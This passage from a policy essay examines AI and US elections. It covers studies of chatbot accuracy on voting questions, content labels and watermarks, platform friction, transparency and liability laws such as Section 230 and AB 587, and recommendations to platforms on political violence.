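The point made in Just Security, that AI-made content still spreads largely through platforms, was about material that someone makes and then posts. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) similarly notes that most people encounter AI content on social media and messaging platforms. The company has an interest in directing attention to those platforms, but it is probably right about images and videos.

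Chatbots answer voters' questions directly, without going through a platform. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a late-September poll of 2,140 American adults, 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot. Fewer wanted it to explain how to vote (12%) or to help them decide whom to vote for (10%). Twelve percent of American adults is tens of millions of people, though AP-NORC described this as "few." Some people also use AI without choosing to. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) cites a Pew survey in which 60% of American adults read the AI summaries above their search results.

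Estimates of how often chatbots mislead voters differ between studies. In June 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, asked six chatbots the kinds of questions that voters ask about registration, identification and mail ballots in ten states. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports that 6% of the English answers were inaccurate and another 6% were outdated. A further 16% were incomplete or unclear, for example because they left out a deadline. Meta's chatbot twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

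OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave an accurate and complete answer 89% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, while the models from Anthropic, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek all scored between 61% and 66%. Every chatbot did worse in Spanish, where 55% of all answers were accurate and complete, compared with 71% in English.

These numbers probably overstate the errors a typical voter would encounter. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states where the rules had recently changed or were in dispute, and they asked each question once. They also tested five of the six chatbots through developer interfaces, which may lack some of the consumer apps' safeguards.

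States United, an organization that works with state officials on elections, got a better result. In fall 2025 it found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's AI answers, and in early 2026 it found none in either. But when asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out candidates 89% of the time. It mentioned the state's official election website in only 39% of its answers overall.

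In January 2024, election officials and other experts tested five leading chatbot models for the AI Democracy Projects (2024). They rated more than half of the answers inaccurate, PBS reported. None of the models correctly explained that Texas voters may not wear a campaign hat at the polls. Chatbots have almost certainly improved since then.

Wrong answers about voting differ from the harms Eisenstat described in 2023 because they can do damage without anyone intending to deceive or any algorithm spreading them. A voter who gets a wrong answer about how to register may miss the deadline. Chatbots handled deliberate falsehoods much better in the ISD test. When de la Fuente and colleagues included misleading claims about election fraud in their English questions, the models usually refuted them, and none endorsed them more than 4% of the time. In this respect, chatbots look better than the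 platforms that let "Stop the Steal" spread.

### Do AI developers have better incentives?

Social media companies mostly display what other people write, while a chatbot's answers are the AI company's own product. Customers who pay for correct answers may leave if they get wrong ones. This gives AI developers a reason to care about accuracy that Facebook did not have in 2018.

They have also done some of what Facebook refused to do. ChatGPT now shows American users registration deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works, which compiles them with state and local election officials. OpenAI also bans political ads and does not allow campaigns to use its products for mass messaging. Richardson writes in *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* that Google also uses official data and Democracy Works. These companies built voting guides for one country even though such guides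 do not scale globally any better than Eisenstat's ad scanner would have.

AI companies may take less care over smaller elections. In the newsletter Anchor Change in 2026, Harbath discussed chatbots' poor answers about the Scottish election and guessed that the companies had not made it a high enough priority. Harbath's guess was that they would prepare for the US midterms first and then adapt that work for other countries. Harbath also thought that AI companies were taking elections seriously and faced hard design choices, since a chatbot that refuses too many political questions, for instance, is paternalistic.

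A company's own tests can also make its safeguards look better than they are. Anthropic reported that its Sonnet 4.6 model searched the web in response to 95% of test questions about the midterms, and concluded that users were consistently getting up-to-date information. But a search does not guarantee a correct answer. In the ISD test, which used different questions and settings but also had web search on, the same model answered only 64% of English questions accurately and completely.

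AI companies' business models are also becoming more like those of social media companies. ChatGPT now carries advertising, and OpenAI promised to keep political ads out only for "this cycle". If advertising becomes a large part of its income, OpenAI will have more reason to keep people talking longer and to learn more about them.

Data scientist Nathan Sanders and security technologist Bruce Schneier predicted this in early 2024. In *Let’s Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI*, published on Schneier on Security, they added a step missing from Eisenstat's argument by naming five features of social media that had harmed society and arguing that AI shares them all. The five are advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopoly. They thought advertising could do more damage in a chatbot than in a feed, because people have learned to scroll past ads but may be unable to tell whether a chatbot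 recommends a product because it is good or because the manufacturer paid.

Sanders and Schneier's analogy between AI and social media works better for surveillance than for virality, because a useful personal assistant has to know a great deal about its user, while most conversations with a chatbot are private. On virality, they had in mind AI-made falsehoods and fake accounts that spread on social media, so that part of their argument still concerns the platforms Eisenstat blames.

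It is uncertain how strongly chatbots will lock in their users. Eisenstat told DWT that users have power because they could leave a platform together, while Sanders and Schneier thought it almost impossible for a whole network of friends to coordinate such a move. People can switch chatbots without persuading their friends to join them, but they may not want to if their current one has learned their habits over years.

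Eisenstat, Sanders and Schneier all conclude that lawmakers should act early. The history of social media is a good reason to do so, since Meta dropped its American fact-checking program as easily as it had adopted it, and AI companies could do the same with their election safeguards. But lawmakers who act early have to guess which harms will matter. Eisenstat's Senate statement, for example, did not mention chatbots that give voters the wrong deadline, so a law aimed only at the dangers it described would have missed that one.

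## What Eisenstat asks of companies and lawmakers

Eisenstat ended the Senate statement with six recommendations. One is mainly for technology companies, which should label AI-made content and help people verify genuine content. Four are mainly for lawmakers, who should consider requiring safety checks before companies release AI products, make developers publish regular reports, change the incentives that AI business models create, and update the laws on election interference and harassment. The last, teaching people to recognize AI-made falsehoods, is for companies, governments and civil society together.

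As evidence of public support, Eisenstat cited a survey in which 84% of Americans worried that generative AI would spread false or misleading information and 87% wanted Congress to require transparency and data privacy. ADL ran the survey through Qualtrics, polling 1,007 American adults from May 1 to 5, 2023. Participants read a short explanation of generative AI, then rated statements about its possible misuses on a six-point scale. The scale had no neutral option, so people without an opinion had to pick a side, which may have raised the 84% figure a little. The 87% figure combines transparency with privacy, so it does not show how many people wanted transparency alone.

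### Labels and content authentication

Eisenstat wanted companies to tell users which content is AI-made, keep records of the harmful AI media they detect, and consider following the authentication standards that the Department of Commerce was developing under President Biden's executive order on AI. Labels counter deception, and authentication could also weaken the liar's dividend, because a newsroom that can prove where a recording came from can rebut a politician who calls it fake.

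The simplest label is a visible notice next to an image or video. A watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is a pattern hidden in the image or sound that software can detect but people normally cannot. Content Credentials, a standard that several large companies support, attaches to the file a record of how, when and by whom the content was made or edited. The record is cryptographically signed so that software can detect tampering.

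Signed records are easy to lose, since a screenshot does not copy them and platforms may strip them when users upload a file. Watermarks survive copying better, but detecting one requires knowing its pattern, and someone who wants to deceive voters can choose a generator that adds none. In *Election Integrity Recommendations for Generative AI Developers*, from the Center for Democracy & Technology, Harper (2024) urged developers to adopt a common standard that social platforms can detect. Even then, a missing mark would prove nothing, since most genuine photographs have none. Viewers who come to expect labels on fakes may also trust unlabeled fakes more.

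At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok, X and other companies signed an accord on deceptive AI content in elections. They promised to attach information about the origin of content "where appropriate", look for deceptive fakes on their platforms and respond to them. Just Security (2024) criticized the vague terms. For example, the accord commits companies to "reasonable precautions" without defining "reasonable". Most company policies covered fakes that impersonate candidates or mislead people about how to vote, but not other AI-made falsehoods about a candidate.

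The companies introduced labels, with mixed results. Meta began putting "Made with AI" on images in May 2024 and changed the wording to "AI info" in July, after photographers complained that the label appeared on real photos they had only retouched. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with Content Credentials to eight platforms, and only YouTube told users it was not real. By then, Donald Trump had revoked the executive order that Eisenstat's recommendation partly relied on.

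Eisenstat admitted to the senators that authentication would not stop recommendation algorithms from spreading falsehoods. An algorithm can keep showing a video to millions of people even after it has been labeled fake. Labels also do nothing about plain lies or real footage with a false caption.

### Friction

Eisenstat's main idea for slowing the spread of falsehoods is friction, which is not among the six recommendations. In the interview with PEN America, Eisenstat compared it to a speed bump. A pause of even a few seconds gives people time to ask whether they believe a headline because it is true or because it provoked an emotional reaction. Eisenstat argued that platforms avoid such pauses because they earn money by keeping people engaged.

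Eisenstat gave the example of Twitter, which in October 2020 began prompting users to add a comment before retweeting a post. As Eisenstat understood it, Twitter "proved" that the prompt slowed the spread of misinformation, then dropped it after the election because it conflicted with the company's business model.

Twitter's own results partly support this. In November 2020, the company reported that retweets had fallen by 23%, quote tweets, which include the user's own comment, had risen by 26%, and total sharing had fallen by 20%. Twitter concluded that the change had slowed the spread of misleading information by reducing sharing overall. But "proved" is too strong, because these figures cover all posts, true and false, and do not show that users became better at telling the two apart.

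When Twitter ended the experiment in December, it gave a different reason from Eisenstat's. It had hoped for thoughtful comments, but 45% of the additional quote tweets contained a single word of agreement, and 70% had fewer than 25 characters. Twitter did not mention money, but a company would be unlikely to admit that motive, and a 20% fall in sharing is the kind of loss Eisenstat had in mind. Eisenstat also mentioned pop-ups that asked users whether they had read an article before sharing it. Twitter had tested these separately, found that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing one, and decided to expand their use. It was therefore still willing to use some friction, but seems to have preferred a kind that reduced sharing less.

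### Teaching people to recognize falsehoods

Education is also meant to make people think before they share. Eisenstat wanted companies to encourage users to check sources, run reverse image searches and compare several accounts, and wanted governments to consider adding media literacy to school curricula. An obvious objection is that this shifts work from companies to users, who have little time to investigate everything they see.

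The evidence suggests that education can help, though some of Eisenstat's techniques suit only certain fakes. The Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* describes the International Panel on the Information Environment's analysis of 24 publications with 33,801 participants. In *Nine Things Platforms Could Do Now to Help Blunt Political Violence* (Hendrix, 2026), a newsletter summarizing recent articles, two of the panel's experts argue that AI-made text is a greater misinformation threat than AI-made images, and that giving people context before they see false content works best. A reverse image search doesn't help with a false article, but a short notice from election officials about a rumor they expect might help if people see it before the rumor.

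### Safety checks before release

Eisenstat suggested that the government explore requiring companies to test AI products and assess their risks before releasing them. ADL's *Submission for NTIA's AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023), sent to a Commerce Department agency five months before the Senate statement, explains how this could work. A red team would try to make the system produce harmful output, imitating skilled attackers and ordinary users who do not understand the risks. Companies would estimate what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Riskier products would face stricter rules, and independent auditors would check whether companies had kept their promises.

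ADL wanted red teams to include civil society groups. Press accounts of the team that tested GPT-4 mentioned none. ADL is itself a civil society group and would gain influence from this, but people who track extremists may well notice dangers that engineers miss.

Neither document specifies which election risks a company should test for, but Harper did. To reduce chatbots' errors about voting, Harper said developers should check their models' answers to common voting questions, tell users how recent the training data is and direct them to official sources. Harper also wanted developers to ban realistic, deceptive images of political figures, but acknowledged that they might be unable to tell deceptive images from harmless ones. In that case, Harper thought, they might temporarily ban realistic images more broadly, which would also stop some satire.

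Critics of mandatory checks usually object that only large companies can afford them. ADL agreed that this objection had some merit and proposed lower fees and help with paperwork for small developers, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already offers small firms. These measures address the cost but not the danger that officials could use safety rules to control political speech.

Congress has not required such checks. Two weeks before the midterms, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *US Election Platform Preparedness 2026* (2026) concluded that, without a duty to disclose information or assess risks, American platforms had little reason to open their systems to scrutiny. The midterms were the first US elections in which every major platform had built AI into its product, and the companies had disclosed little about how they tested the new features or how far those features had replaced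 human staff.

### Transparency

The Senate statement called for regular public reports from AI developers. The June 2023 essay went further, calling for platforms to publish their content policies and enforcement data and to give outside researchers and auditors access to data. For generative AI, Eisenstat wanted lawmakers to consider requiring information about training data and better explainability, meaning the ability to show why a system reached a particular decision.

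Giving researchers access to platforms' internal data would probably help elections the most. They could measure how many people saw a fake and whether the algorithm recommended it to them, which none of the feed experiments on Facebook and X did. Explainability matters less here because a voter looking at a deepfake needs to know who made it rather than why the generator produced those pixels. Developers also cannot yet fully explain how a large model produces an answer.

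Critics say disclosure could expose private data and trade secrets, or help people evade the rules. ADL replied that transparency is a matter of degree, and that the public could receive summaries while independent researchers received more detailed, anonymized data. It also argued that some users will try to evade the rules whether or not a company publishes them.

Eisenstat's model for public reporting was AB 587, a 2022 California law that ADL had helped draft. It required large social media companies to publish their content rules and report twice a year on how they enforced them. In *Statement for the Record*, written for a House hearing in March, Eisenstat (2023) argued that the law was compatible with the First Amendment because it made platforms disclose their policies without forcing them to adopt any.

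X sued, and in September 2024 a federal appeals court sided with the company on the most contested part of the law, which required each platform to report whether and how it defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court held that this requirement probably compelled companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce those provisions, though companies must still publish their terms of service. Eisenstat had defended the law, but the state can no longer enforce the reporting requirement for the categories that mattered most to ADL. A law that required only numbers, such as how many posts a company removed and how many people had seen them, might have a better chance in court.

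Eisenstat's model for a federal law was the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would have given researchers more data and made platforms disclose information about advertising, recommendation algorithms and widely viewed posts. A bipartisan group of senators reintroduced it in 2023. Eisenstat called it the closest Congress had come to meaningful action on transparency, but wanted it to also cover generative AI. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and the United States still has no such law. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a legal right to platform data.

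Lawmakers have done more about AI developers, though mostly not with elections in mind. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. Both laws concern disasters such as mass deaths, so they would not normally cover a fake recording of a candidate or a wrong registration deadline. California's AB 2013 and the EU's AI Act also require developers to publish a summary of their training data. This is close to what Eisenstat requested, but voters cannot learn much from such a summary about how a chatbot will answer their questions.

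The EU's rules cover elections best. Article 50 of the AI Act, which Hendrix noted would take effect on August 2, 2026, requires AI companies to mark synthetic content so that software can recognize it, and requires those who publish deepfakes, including political ones, to disclose them. The AI Act also classifies systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, and the Digital Services Act requires risk assessments that cover elections.

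### Section 230 and liability

Eisenstat did not tell the senators how to change AI companies' incentives. The House statement is more definite and proposes updating Section 230 without repealing it. Eisenstat wanted to keep the provision that protects platforms when they remove harmful content, but thought courts had stretched the immunity for users' posts to cover harm caused by the companies' own tools. One such tool, Eisenstat noted, automatically generated Facebook business pages for terrorist groups, including ISIS. Eisenstat wanted people with valid claims about such harm to be able to sue the companies.

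ADL had made a similar argument to the Supreme Court in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations of terrorist videos. The court decided the case in May 2023 without ruling on Section 230.

Eisenstat's proposal would do little about most election falsehoods. Losing immunity only allows a case to proceed, and the person suing must still show that the company broke a law. As Eisenstat acknowledged, most online hate speech is legal in the United States. So are most false claims about elections. The change could matter more for defamation or for threats against election officials. Its opponents fear that platforms would also remove lawful posts to avoid lawsuits.

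Whether Section 230 covers what a chatbot writes is a separate dispute. *Generative AI and Section 230* (2026), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that the law protects a company whose AI repeats information published elsewhere, as a search engine does, but not one whose AI fabricates harmful content. Many answers fall between these two cases because the user's prompt and the model both shape them. *Generative AI Is the Next Challenge for Section 230* (2023), from ITIF, a technology policy think tank, urges Congress to extend the protection to AI-generated content so that lawsuits do not stifle innovation.

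Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the opposite. Hawley's office announced their bill to deny immunity for any claim based on generative AI in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023). Hawley tried to pass it by unanimous consent that December, and a coalition that included the American Civil Liberties Union and EFF opposed it, according to Akin Gump's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023). The coalition's letter, published by R Street Institute as *S. 1993 Coalition Letter* (2023), warned that websites now use AI so widely to recommend and moderate posts that the bill could make them liable for almost everything users publish. It also noted that the lawmakers who wrote Section 230 do not think it protects generative AI tools.

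The bill did not pass, and EFF wants courts to settle the question case by case. By EFF's reasoning, a chatbot would be protected if it repeated an outdated registration deadline from a website, but not if it invented one. A voter who missed the chance to register because of the invented date would still need a law to sue under.

### Penalties for people who misuse AI

Eisenstat also wanted lawmakers to update the laws on election interference and the harassment of election officials to better deter people from using AI for these purposes. The New Hampshire robocall shows that older laws can be used to punish some cases, but not reliably. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the call, $6 million in 2024, but in 2025 a state jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

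Many states have gone further than Eisenstat asked by restricting the political deepfakes themselves, and courts have ruled against some of these laws. In 2024 California banned the distribution of certain deceptive AI content about candidates around elections, and required large platforms to remove or label it. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video imitating Kamala Harris's voice, and others sued. A federal judge blocked the ban that October and struck it down in August 2025 because it violated the First Amendment. The judge also struck down the requirement on platforms because it conflicted with Section 230. In January 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota declined on procedural grounds to block a similar law, and did not decide whether it was constitutional.

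Laws against false information about voting procedures have a stronger legal basis. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court indicated that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about how to vote. Such laws have the same narrow scope as Eisenstat's ad-screening plan at Facebook. They would cover a call that gives voters the wrong election date, but not a fake video that makes a candidate look corrupt.

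### Advice to platforms on political violence

Eisenstat's advice on political violence is for companies and does not depend on new laws. Eisenstat and colleagues made seven recommendations to platforms in May 2024:

1. Prepare for threats and plan for crises.
2. Enforce clear election policies all year.
3. Stop exempting politicians and other influential users from the rules.
4. Expand the teams that work on elections and extremism.
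5. Explain important moderation decisions.
6. Work with researchers, civil society and, where appropriate, government.
7. Develop industry standards, perhaps through a body like the one that technology companies use against terrorism.

The three were not optimistic. They wrote in Just Security that platforms had largely ignored the advice of a similar group, which Eisenstat and Kreiss had convened before the 2020 election.

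The June 2026 report contains nine recommendations. In their article about it, Eisenstat and Hendrix again call for preparation, clear policies and equal enforcement. They give more prominence to protecting people who receive threats. They also want platforms to stop rewarding inflammatory content, by redesigning recommendation algorithms and ending payments for posts that deny election results or glorify violence. In the 2024 list, payments came up mainly in connection with politicians and other influential users.

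The call for policies on AI-generated deception is new, since none of the seven recommendations in 2024 mentioned it. Eisenstat and Hendrix also want platforms to slow the spread of inflammatory viral posts during a crisis, whether or not AI made them.

By 2026 they expected less of the companies and thought platforms were unlikely to prepare even as well as they had for 2020 or 2024. They wrote partly to create a public record, so that executives could not later claim that nobody had warned them. After the midterms, Christopher's *Midterms highlight rise in hate speech* described how a nonprofit that monitors online harm had examined replies on X to ten candidates in close races. The nonprofit found that violent threats and wishes of harm rose fivefold before the election.
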